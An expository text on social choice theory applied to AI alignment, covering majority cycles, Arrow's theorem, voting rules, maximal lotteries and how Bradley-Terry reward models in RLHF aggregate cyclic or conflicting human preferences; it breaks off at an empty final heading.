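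Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that without an unbeaten point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Norman Schofield extended this to preferences that don't depend on distance, given enough dimensions. This is often called the *chaos theorem*. In the triangle, two people are indifferent between a point and its mirror image across the line joining them, so both prefer a point just short of the mirror image to the original. Repeating this step across each side in turn can move the outcome as far away as we like, even to places all three people hate.

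The chaos theorem assumes an unlimited supply of options and somebody who picks the order of the votes. It doesn't give the probability that five particular candidates form a cycle, which can be low in any number of dimensions. If people's ideal points are spread symmetrically around a centre, as in a bell curve, the majority always prefers the option closer to the centre, so the population has no cycles, and they can appear only by chance in a sample of voters. In one simulation of this general kind, the frequency of cycles fell from 5% with 100 voters to 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000. The people on the clock face lack this symmetry, and replacing each of them with a thousand people with the same ideal point leaves their cycle exactly as strong. Separate clusters of people therefore seem more worrying than extra dimensions alone.

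### What real votes look like

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four large collections of ranked ballots for a Condorcet winner.

| Ballots | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

Of the 1,936 elections in the three sets, 16 (0.8%) had no Condorcet winner, and Todd and Volić mark two of the Scottish cases as ties. The online polls are mostly small. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine choices, and small polls produce many ties as well as cycles. In a separate count of non-political polls on the same website, 17% of polls with at least 10 votes had cycles, but only 2.1% of those with at least 100 did. We'd expect this drop if most of the cycles were due to chance, although large polls may also involve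 different kinds of questions.

Both American cases were very close. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, with roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had swapped the two, Arab would have beaten everyone. In an Oakland school board election in 2022, the three margins were 557, 299 and 46 votes. In the running example, by contrast, the smallest margin is 20 percentage points.

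Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review of 37 studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4%. The true rate is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. Other researchers have since used opinion surveys to reconstruct voters' rankings in 253 elections across 59 countries, and found almost no statistically robust cycles.

The rate also varies with what is being ranked. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, Boehmer and Schaar gathered 7,582 "elections", which include sports results and music charts as well as surveys. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of elections overall but in only 37% of city rankings. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city was unbeaten but tied with at least one other.

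Cycles are less likely in political elections because they usually have few candidates and many voters, and the candidates often line up from left to right. Responses to an open-ended prompt can differ in length, tone, caution and accuracy all at once, so a cycle rate below 1% in elections is weak evidence of how common cycles are among such responses.

### The missing evidence on language models

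There is very little direct evidence on how often cycles occur in preferences over language model responses. Measuring this would require the same people to compare at least three responses to the same prompt, and no one seems to have published a cycle rate from such data.

The closest large dataset for counting cycles is Community Alignment, which has 2,582 prompts with at least 10 annotators each, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). But the choices analysed in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) are single favourites out of four responses, which settle only three of a person's six pairwise preferences. Condorcet's examples showed that two groups can have identical first choices even though only one has a cycle. Counting cycles would also require that a prompt's annotators all saw the same four responses.

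The Habermas machine is an AI system that drafts statements for a group to agree on. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) says that group members give full rankings of four of its statements. Someone with access to these rankings could count the cycles, though small groups would produce some by chance.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses votes from LMArena, a website where users choose between answers from two language models. In the pooled votes, no other model in the paper's set beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result isn't evidence about how often preferences between individual responses form cycles, because the votes compare models and come from different people with different prompts. The paper also gives an example of a cycle among Spanish-speaking users, using invented numbers with an 80% majority at each step.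 Those shares add up to 2.4, so no group of people with transitive preferences could produce them.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses a dataset of cyclic preferences, but it creates the cycles by switching criteria between comparisons. For example, it compares A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. These cycles can therefore exist even if no majority of people holds those preferences.

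A reliable measurement would need more people per prompt than most datasets have. With 10 people, the standard error on a pairwise share near one half is about 16 percentage points, so a true 60% majority can't be distinguished from a tie. With 100 people, the standard error is 5 points, which is just about small enough to detect the weakest majority in the running example.

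## Choosing one outcome when majority preference is cyclic

A group may have to choose one option even when its majority preferences form a cycle. In the running example (40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB), A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the order of the votes. C wins if A and B go first, A wins if B and C go first, and B wins if C and A go first. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any outcome by putting that option last.

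### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. He looked for a way to turn people's rankings into a group ranking that would meet a few modest requirements, and proved in 1951 that there isn't one. *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure gives an answer whatever rankings people hold.
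- *Social ordering*: the answer is always a ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and never a loop.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group always adopts.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B. If people change their minds about C alone, A and B stay in the same order.

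With three or more options and at least two people, no procedure meets all five.

The three rankings in the running example are also the core of a standard proof. A set of people is *decisive* if, for any two options, the group ranks one above the other whenever everyone in the set does. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Split any decisive set into two parts, and suppose the first part ranks ABC, the second ranks BCA and everybody outside the set ranks CAB. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group must rank B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, it agrees with the first part and nobody else. If it doesn't, then C is at least level with A, so B is above A, which only the second part prefers. Either way, the group ranks some pair as one of the two parts does, even though everyone else has the opposite preference.

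That part is decisive on every pair. Suppose it is the first part, which got A above C, and its members now rank ACB, while everybody else ranks C first and orders A and B however they like. The group still ranks A above C, by independence, and C above B, by weak Pareto, so it must rank A above B, whatever the other people's views on A and B. By independence, the first part always gets A above B when its members want it. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. So every decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

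Majority voting escapes this argument by giving up social ordering. In the argument's first step, majority voting ranks B above C, C above A and A above B, so nothing follows about who is decisive. Arrow defended social ordering by arguing that a collective choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it, which is the agenda problem described above. Requiring transitivity for strict preferences but not for ties is enough to avoid that problem. But Allan Gibbard showed that this weaker requirement, combined with Arrow's other conditions, always produces an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way when they agree and who can each veto a strict preference against their own.

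Giving up unrestricted domain works if people's preferences are single-peaked or have some other structure that prevents cycles. Most voting rules instead give up independence.

### Four voting rules on the running example

*Plurality* counts first places, so A wins with 40%, ahead of B with 35% and C with 25%. It violates independence. If a quarter of the ABC people switch to CAB, nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A now has 30% of the first places and B still has 35%. As a way of ranking options, plurality also violates weak Pareto. If everybody ranks ABC, B and C tie with no first places, although everybody prefers B to C.

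The *Borda count* gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it. Dividing the average number of points by the number of other options gives the Borda score, which is the probability that a random person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative. With three options, it is the average of the option's two pairwise shares:

- A: (65% + 40%) / 2 = 0.525
- B: (35% + 75%) / 2 = 0.55
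- C: (25% + 60%) / 2 = 0.425

B wins, even though 65% of people prefer A to B. The other 35% rank B two places above A, while the 65% rank A only one place above B, so the points are 70 to 65 in B's favour. A reward model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons ranks the options in the same order.

If we remove C, the Borda count becomes a simple majority vote, and A beats B by 0.65 to 0.35. So the verdict on A and B depends on whether C is available. Arrow's independence condition is different, because it keeps the list of options fixed and changes people's preferences. Arrow seems to have confused the two when he illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the poll. Borda fails Arrow's condition as well. If the people who rank BCA switch to BAC, A's score rises to 0.70 while B's stays at 0.55, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

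This sensitivity to C may be a strength or a weakness of the Borda count. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives a weaker version of independence that Borda satisfies, which lets the choice between two options also depend on how many options each person ranks between them. That number could roughly indicate how strongly someone prefers one to the other. But it could also just reflect which options happen to be on the list, and people can exploit it by misreporting their rankings. If ABC people making up slightly more than 5% of the population pretend to rank ACB, B loses enough points for A to win.

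*Copeland's rule* ranks options by their number of pairwise wins minus their number of losses. Each option in the running example has one win and one loss, so all three tie. Only the sizes of the majorities can separate the options in a three-way loop, and Copeland's rule ignores them. It also violates independence, because the same move from BCA to BAC gives A two wins and breaks its tie with B.

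*Kemeny's rule* chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences across the population. ABC agrees with the 65% who prefer A to B, the 75% who prefer B to C and the 40% who prefer A to C, for a total of 1.80 preferences per person. The next best is BCA, with 1.70. In a loop of three, Kemeny's rule always keeps the two strongest majorities and reverses the weakest, which here is the 60% who prefer C to A, so A comes first. But if everybody moved B to the bottom of their ranking, the rule would put C above A, so it violates independence too.

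| Rule | Result | Arrow's condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | a loop | social ordering |
| Plurality | A | independence, weak Pareto |
| Borda | B | independence |
| Copeland | three-way tie | independence |
| Kemeny | ABC, so A | independence |

These rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. If 60% of people rank ABC and 40% rank BCA, A is the Condorcet winner and most people's first choice, but B wins the Borda count. Copeland and Kemeny both choose A. Their winners always come from the *Smith set*, the smallest set of options in which every member beats every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that option. In the running example it contains all three, so it doesn't narrow the choice.

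The Smith set can even include an option that everybody ranks below another. Suppose we add an option D to the running example and everybody ranks it immediately below C. The rankings are now ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. Since 60% prefer D to A, majority preference runs in a loop from A to B to C to D and back to A, so all four are in the Smith set. Choosing at random from the Smith set would sometimes pick D, which is a mistake because everybody prefers C. If we choose at random, we need to set the probabilities more carefully.

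### Maximal lotteries

We can look for a lottery over options that no other lottery beats, instead of a single option that no other option beats. To compare two lotteries, draw one option from each and ask a randomly chosen person which they prefer. A *maximal lottery* wins this comparison at least as often as it loses, whatever the other lottery is. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed it independently and studied it in more detail in 1984.

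We can think of this as a game between two players who each name an option without seeing the other's choice. The column player then pays the row player the majority margin, in percentage points, of the row player's option over the column player's:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | −20 |
| B | −30 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 20 | −50 | 0 |

This game is like rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. It is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games always have an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Because this game treats both players alike, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least zero. The strategies with this guarantee are exactly the maximal lotteries, so at least one maximal lottery always exists. If the number of voters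 is odd and nobody is indifferent between options, there is only one.

To find the lottery for the running example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of naming A, B and C. The average payoffs against each option are:

- against A: 20c − 30b
- against B: 30a − 50c
- against C: 50b − 20a

None of these can be negative. If c were zero, b would also have to be zero by the first line, leaving only A, which loses to C. The same argument works for the other two options, so all three probabilities must be positive.

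If the opponent copies our lottery, neither side has an advantage, so the three payoffs weighted by a, b and c add up to zero. No payoff is negative and every weight is positive, so each payoff must be zero. This gives 30b = 20c, 30a = 50c and 50b = 20a, so a, b and c are in the ratio 50 : 20 : 30. The maximal lottery is therefore 50% A, 20% B and 30% C.

The same steps work for any three options in a cycle. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets the largest probability because only C beats it, and C loses heavily to B.

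Adding D leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged, and D gets zero. Against the lottery, D gains 10 points on average from its margin over A but loses 10 to B and 30 to C. Fishburn showed that a maximal lottery gives no probability to an option if everybody prefers the same other option to it. It also never picks an option outside the Smith set, and it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

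Maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's result by giving up a social ordering. Comparisons between lotteries can still be cyclic, since "certainly A", "certainly B" and "certainly C" are lotteries too, and they beat each other in the same loop as before. But some lottery is now unbeaten, which gives us a best choice without a consistent ranking of the rest.

### The axioms that single out this rule

Other lotteries are possible. *Random dictatorship*, for example, picks a person at random and chooses that person's favourite. In the running example, this gives A a 40% chance, B 35% and C 25%. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, show that two axioms rule out every method except maximal lotteries.

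The first, *population-consistency*, requires that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, the two groups combined choose it too. The second, *composition-consistency*, applies to variants, which are options that everybody ranks next to each other. Adding a variant of one option shouldn't change the probability of any other option, and the variants should divide their total probability as they would if they were the only options.

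The Borda count fails the second axiom. Suppose we add a slightly worse copy of A to the running example, which everybody ranks immediately below A. The average points are now 2.05 for A, 1.45 each for B and C, and 1.05 for the copy, so the winner changes from B to A. Under plurality, a copy can make A lose instead. If half of the ABC people preferred the copy, A and its copy would each get 20% of the first places, and B would win with 35%. With a maximal lottery, B still has a 20% chance of being chosen and C a 30% chance in both cases.

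Brandl and colleagues also prove that no rule without chance satisfies both axioms, if we exclude rules that routinely leave large ties. One reason is that population-consistency can conflict with choosing the Condorcet winner. Suppose one group has 30 people, with ten each ranking ACB, CBA and BAC. This is a balanced cycle, so a rule without chance would naturally declare a three-way tie. In a second group of 30, 16 people rank ABC and 14 rank BAC, so A is the Condorcet winner. A is an acceptable choice in both groups, so population-consistency requires it to be acceptable in the combined group. But B is the Condorcet winner there, beating A by 34 to 26 and C by 40 to 20. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict because they choose an equal lottery over all three options for the first group and A for certain for the second. The groups have no choice in common, so population-consistency doesn't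 apply.

The proof also relies on some technical conditions, such as that small changes in people's preferences don't make the chosen lotteries change abruptly. Brandl and colleagues give a second version that replaces composition-consistency with two requirements: the rule must choose Condorcet winners, and adding variants must not affect the other options. Random dictatorship is population-consistent and meets the second requirement, but it often fails to choose a Condorcet winner.

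Using the margins themselves in the game needs a justification, because using their cubes would also handle variants properly. In the running example, cubes would give 78% A, 5% B and 17% C. Population-consistency rules out cubes, but only when there are at least four possible options, so the theorem needs that many. Someone who only ever chooses among three options therefore has weaker reasons for giving A 50% rather than 78%.

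### Objections to deciding by chance

Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that using a lottery to choose the US president would be highly controversial, but they point out that ancient Athens chose officials by lot and regarded this as a principal characteristic of democracy. The political scientists Felsenthal and Machover, who discussed maximal lotteries in 1992, thought the method was as fair as any could be, but that the public might not accept so much reliance on chance. The computer scientists Rivest and Shen recommended it for practical use in 2010.

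How much this matters depends on how often the lottery would be random. A maximal lottery uses chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, which happened in fewer than 1% of the political elections in the previous section. Even then, it usually excludes most options. In simulations by Brandt and Seedig with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had a positive probability. Random dictatorship, by contrast, uses chance in almost every election. But this defence of maximal lotteries is weaker for open-ended prompts if cycles turn out to be common among the responses.

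People may also dislike risk and prefer a certain but mediocre option to a lottery that is better on average. This matters less for decisions that a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch or which song to play next, because good and bad draws even out. If the options can be divided, the group doesn't need a lottery. For example, a radio station could give three kinds of music 50%, 20% and 30% of its airtime.

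However, a majority will still prefer another outcome to the one the lottery picks. If the draw picks A, for example, 60% of people would rather have C. The lottery guarantees only that, before the draw, no other proposal would have won a comparison with it. If the group can reopen the question afterwards, it faces the same cycle again.

I think the oddest feature of the rule is what happens when an option becomes more popular.

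Suppose 40% of people rank ABC, 30% rank BCA, 25% rank CAB and 5% rank BAC. A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 10, so the lottery is 56% A, 11% B and 33% C. Now suppose the 5% switch from BAC to ABC. A's margin over B rises to 40, and the lottery becomes 50% A, 10% B and 40% C. A's probability falls even though more people rank it first, because C's probability depends on how badly B loses to A, and B is the option that beats C.

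This also gives people a reason to lie. If those 5% truly rank ABC, they do better by claiming to rank BAC, which makes their favourite more likely and their least favourite less likely. Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only lottery rules that never reward lying and never choose an option when everybody prefers another.

### Reaching the lottery with an urn

Computing a maximal lottery normally requires somebody to collect everyone's preferences and solve the game. Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *A natural adaptive process for collective decision-making*, describe a way to approximate one with an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option. The starting mix of labels can be anything. Each round works as follows:

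1. With a small probability, called the *mutation rate*, someone draws one ball, relabels it with an option chosen at random, and puts it back.
2. Otherwise, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and says which of the two options they prefer. That option is the group's decision for the round.
3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and returns both balls to the urn. If the labels were the same, nothing changes.

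Relabelling is essential because if the urn always contained equal numbers of A, B and C balls, each option would win in proportion to its Borda score. In the running example, when the two labels differ, B would win 37% of the time, A 35% and C 28%. With relabelling, each option faces opponents in proportion to their recent success. Starting from equal numbers, B increases at first because it beats C so heavily. As B becomes common, A does better because it beats B, and then C does better because it beats A. At 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, each option gains as many balls as it loses on average, the same balance that defined the maximal lottery.

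Without mutation, the urn doesn't settle at this point. If there were so many balls that chance averaged out, the mix would circle the point forever. The product a^0.5 · b^0.2 · c^0.3, where a, b and c are the shares of the balls, would stay constant, so the circle would neither shrink nor grow. The average over each full circuit would be 50%, 20% and 30%. With a limited number of balls, random fluctuations eventually eliminate an option. If C disappears first, A usually takes over the urn, and because no C balls are left, the group keeps A even though 60% prefer C to A.

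Mutation brings back lost options and makes the circles spiral inwards. It also moves the resting point slightly, to about 51% A, 21% B and 28% C in the running example with a mutation rate of 4%. Brandl and Brandt prove that we can make the approximation as close as we like by choosing a low enough mutation rate and then a large enough urn. The order matters because if mutations are too rare for the size of the urn, the urn spends most of its time filled with a single option.

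Under these conditions, the mix in the urn is close to a maximal lottery in all but a small fraction of rounds. Its long-run average and the frequencies with which each option wins are also close to a maximal lottery. But the mix never stops changing, and it occasionally moves far from the maximal lottery. The individual decisions also keep switching between A, B and C, as they should if the group is following a lottery.

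Brandl and Brandt simulated the balanced three-way cycle with 5,000 balls, a 4% mutation rate and 500,000 rounds. Every ball started with the same label, but the mix moved close to one third of each option and stayed nearby most of the time. In another simulation, with a Condorcet winner and only 50 balls, at least 90% of the balls had the winner's label in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards. By then, the process had sampled only 160 of the 900 voters.

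Voters never have to rank all the options, and they can join, leave or change their minds while the process is running. A voter who cares only about the current round has no reason to lie, because they are choosing between two options, but one who cares about later rounds may gain by lying, since each answer changes the urn. The guarantees hold only in the long run. Over a limited number of rounds, the process can choose badly, even picking options that everybody thinks are worse than another, and it may need a very large urn to get close to the lottery. It therefore suits a radio station, which chooses repeatedly, better than a committee that meets once.

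## What a single reward score does with a cyclic population

Developers of language models ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit scores to these comparisons, and train the model to produce responses with high scores. The scores combine people's preferences into a single ranking of the responses, as a voting rule would.

### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, starts from a base model that can already answer prompts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure:

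1. People look at two responses to a prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a *reward model*, a function that gives each response to a prompt a single number r, to predict those answers.
3. They adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

The second step normally assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that scores 2 points more than another wins 88% of the time. The *Bradley-Terry loss* for one comparison is

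−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the two scores differ by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 when the person preferred the higher-scoring response and 2.13 when they preferred the other. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total loss, which is equivalent to making the recorded answers as likely as possible.

If the third step works perfectly, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

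### Why the scores can't form a cycle

A reward model would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) to reproduce the majorities in the running example (40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB), but no three numbers satisfy all three inequalities. The Bradley-Terry model also restricts the sizes of the majorities, since the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1 because the score differences around the loop add up to zero. In the running example, the odds multiply to about 8.4.

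Training still produces scores. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit is about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. (Only the differences matter, so we can add any constant to all three.)

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The scores get two of the three majorities wrong and rank the options BAC, an order that nobody in the population holds. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since these are the best scores even with unlimited data.

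The predictions are all close to 50%, but the third step of RLHF can turn small gaps in reward into large gaps in how often the model gives each response. Suppose the base model gives A, B and C equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives B 38% of the time, A 35% and C 27%. With β = 50, it gives B 97% of the time, although 65% of people prefer A to B.

### Why the fit follows the Borda count

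Suppose developers choose each pair by drawing two responses independently from a fixed mix, in which response z has share q(z). Suppose also that they have unlimited data, and that the reward model can give every response any score. If we raise the score of one response y slightly, the average loss changes at a rate proportional to

Σ q(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)],

where the sum runs over all responses z. The bracket is the predicted share of people who prefer y to z minus the actual share. At the lowest loss this sum must be zero, since otherwise moving r(y) up or down would reduce the loss further. So for every response y,

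Σ q(z) · P(y over z) = Σ q(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, the probability that a random person prefers y to a response drawn from the mix. The right side is the same probability as predicted by the fitted scores r. Every response is compared with the same mix, so the right side increases with r. Because the two sides are equal, the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda scores.

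If one response wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. Developers can avoid this by adding a small penalty for large scores, which doesn't change how the responses rank.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and then to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. All three assumed that the shares came from a Bradley-Terry model, but the derivation above works for any table of shares, including a cyclic one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* and examined what it means when people disagree.

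In the running example, B wins because few people rank it last (25%, compared with 35% for A and 40% for C). Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability, and note the classic complaint that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. Like the Borda count, the fit can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as one case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context if developers pool the answers anonymously. So is the instruction an annotator was following, if some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. Other examples are random errors of judgement and facts available to the annotator but not to the model, such as the date.

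The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave the grants out. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from a mention of the grants and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning them adds 3.2 points on average, but 80% of users still prefer the response that leaves them out.

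More data can't solve this, because the comparisons would look the same if the low-income students gained only 2 points and the average benefit were negative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. They also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in people's own orderings, which explains why strong feelings count for little. The Borda order matches the order of average benefits if hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and equally spread for every response, which might be true of errors of judgement but isn't true of differences in income.

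They tested the effect of mixed instructions using a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response to an ordinary prompt, so dropping the helpfulness data isn't a solution.

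Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context matters for that response. In the better of two versions, ranking responses by a score near the bottom of the distribution reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13%, while helpfulness accuracy was 66% instead of 68%.

Whether this can represent a cycle depends on the shape of the distributions. With bell curves, the response with the higher mean always wins more than half of the comparisons, so the majorities can't form a cycle. Distributions of other shapes can form one, as the dice in the first section do. But ranking responses by any one point of their distributions reduces each distribution to a single score again.

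### The winner depends on what gets sampled

The Borda score depends on the mix of opponents, which developers often draw from a language model. Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in the sampled responses. If we count a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, the Borda scores in the running example are:

- A: 0.50a + 0.65b + 0.40c
- B: 0.35a + 0.50b + 0.75c
- C: 0.60a + 0.25b + 0.50c

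Since the shares add up to 1, A's score minus B's is 0.15 − 0.5c, where c is C's share of the sample. A therefore scores higher than B when C makes up less than 30% of the sample, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A beats B directly, and B's advantage comes entirely from doing better against C than A does, which counts for less when there are fewer C responses.

The same calculation shows that A scores above C when b is more than 20%, and B scores above C when a is less than 50%. Any of the three options can come first:

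| Sample (A / B / C) | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal thirds | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.450 | B |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 0.540 | 0.490 | 0.440 | A |
| 60% / 15% / 25% | 0.498 | 0.473 | 0.523 | C |
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | tie |

The tie in the last row occurs at the maximal lottery from the previous section, because no option gains or loses against it on average. With any other mix, some option scores highest and training favours it. If developers then collect new comparisons from the retrained model, the result may change again. For example, if the model has learned to give A most of the time, C will score highest in the new sample.

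Leaving out a whole comparison has an even larger effect. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) consider a population with the same three rankings and a dataset that never compares A with C. They call the preferences for A over B and for B over C unanimous. These are only majority preferences, but the argument needs only majorities. The best scores then satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so A comes first.

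With the shares in the running example, the scores would match both observed comparisons exactly, so the problem would not be visible in the data. But the scores would also predict that 85% of people prefer A to C, when 60% prefer C to A. This happens because the scores fill in the missing comparison as if the population's preferences were transitive, and in a cyclic population they aren't. Leaving out A against B instead puts B first, and leaving out B against C puts C first. The Borda result doesn't apply to these datasets, because it needs every response to face the same mix of opponents.

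### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words, so a sample can contain many versions of one response and few of another. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call such versions approximate clones. They ask that adding a clone barely change the existing scores, and that the clone get almost the same score as the original. All these differences should shrink to zero as the clone becomes more similar to the original. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit doesn't meet this requirement.

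In the running example, B comes first when A, B and C are sampled equally. If a near-copy of B is added and all four responses are sampled equally, C's share falls from 33% to 25%. This is below the 30% threshold, so adding the copy moves A ahead of B into first place.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the sample. For example, suppose responses are points in a unit square and the sample contains three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add an approximate clone of the third response at (0.9, 1), the weights of the first two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the clone and its original share the remaining 0.42. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that people's preferences change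 gradually from one response to a similar one.

Procaccia and colleagues also compared the two methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, adding near-copies shifted the highest average score from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. They say that the example doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

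Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on how we measure the distance between responses. In the running example, A beats B if responses like C fill less than 30% of the space, and loses if they fill more. Weighting removes the accidents of sampling, but someone still has to decide how much space each kind of response takes up.

### Reward models that reverse a unanimous preference

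The problems so far arise even if the reward model can assign any score to each response. Such a model still scores X above Y when everybody prefers X to Y, because X then does at least as well as Y against every opponent.

Real reward models are more limited, because they have to score responses that nobody has compared. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study *linear* reward models, which score each response as a weighted sum of its known features. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can reverse a unanimous preference.

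A version of their example needs only two features. Let X have the features (2, 1), Y (1, 1) and Z (0, 0). Suppose 60% of people rank X over Y over Z, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The best fit spaces the scores evenly, with about 0.54 for X, 0.27 for Y and 0 for Z. The reward model produces these scores with a weight of 0.27 on the first feature and zero on the second.

We now add a near-copy of each response with slightly less of the first feature. The copy of Z also has slightly more of the second, which puts it at (−0.02, 0.01). Everybody prefers this copy to Z. The 60% like both features but care four times as much about the second, so the gain outweighs the loss. The 40% dislike the first feature, and the copy has less of it. The copies are so close to the originals that they hardly change the fitted weights. The reward model still puts a positive weight on the first feature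 and almost none on the second, so it scores the copy below Z.

The majority preference has no cycle here because it is the ranking that 60% of people hold. A linear reward model could reproduce that ranking with different weights, but most of the comparisons are between responses that are far apart, and these comparisons largely determine the weights.

Ge and colleagues also show that no linear rule can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences if it uses only which response wins each pairwise majority. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response that wins the most pairwise majorities, provided some linear reward could produce the resulting order without violating a unanimous preference. This method assumes that a linear reward model can represent each person's ranking.

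Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) do not make this assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They point out an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but say that the theorem still holds once it is corrected. They also describe recent work in which Hollender and Kraiczy show that adding products and powers of the features up to a fixed degree doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy find that the fit respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, but that it can still contradict a consistent set of majorities.

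Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each response's linear score, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies all the unanimous and majority preferences. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order, so putting the middle one first requires a correction. If no correction is needed, a linear reward can satisfy all the preferences by itself. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it, but keeps every unanimous preference. In the running example, it drops at least one of the three majority preferences.

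The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so developers can't use them to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore give a second method that also reduces the errors of the linear part. On a dataset with separate labels from each annotator, it made 16% fewer errors on unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry fit, but it doesn't guarantee that the linear part respects either kind of preference.

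### When reward learning does follow the majority

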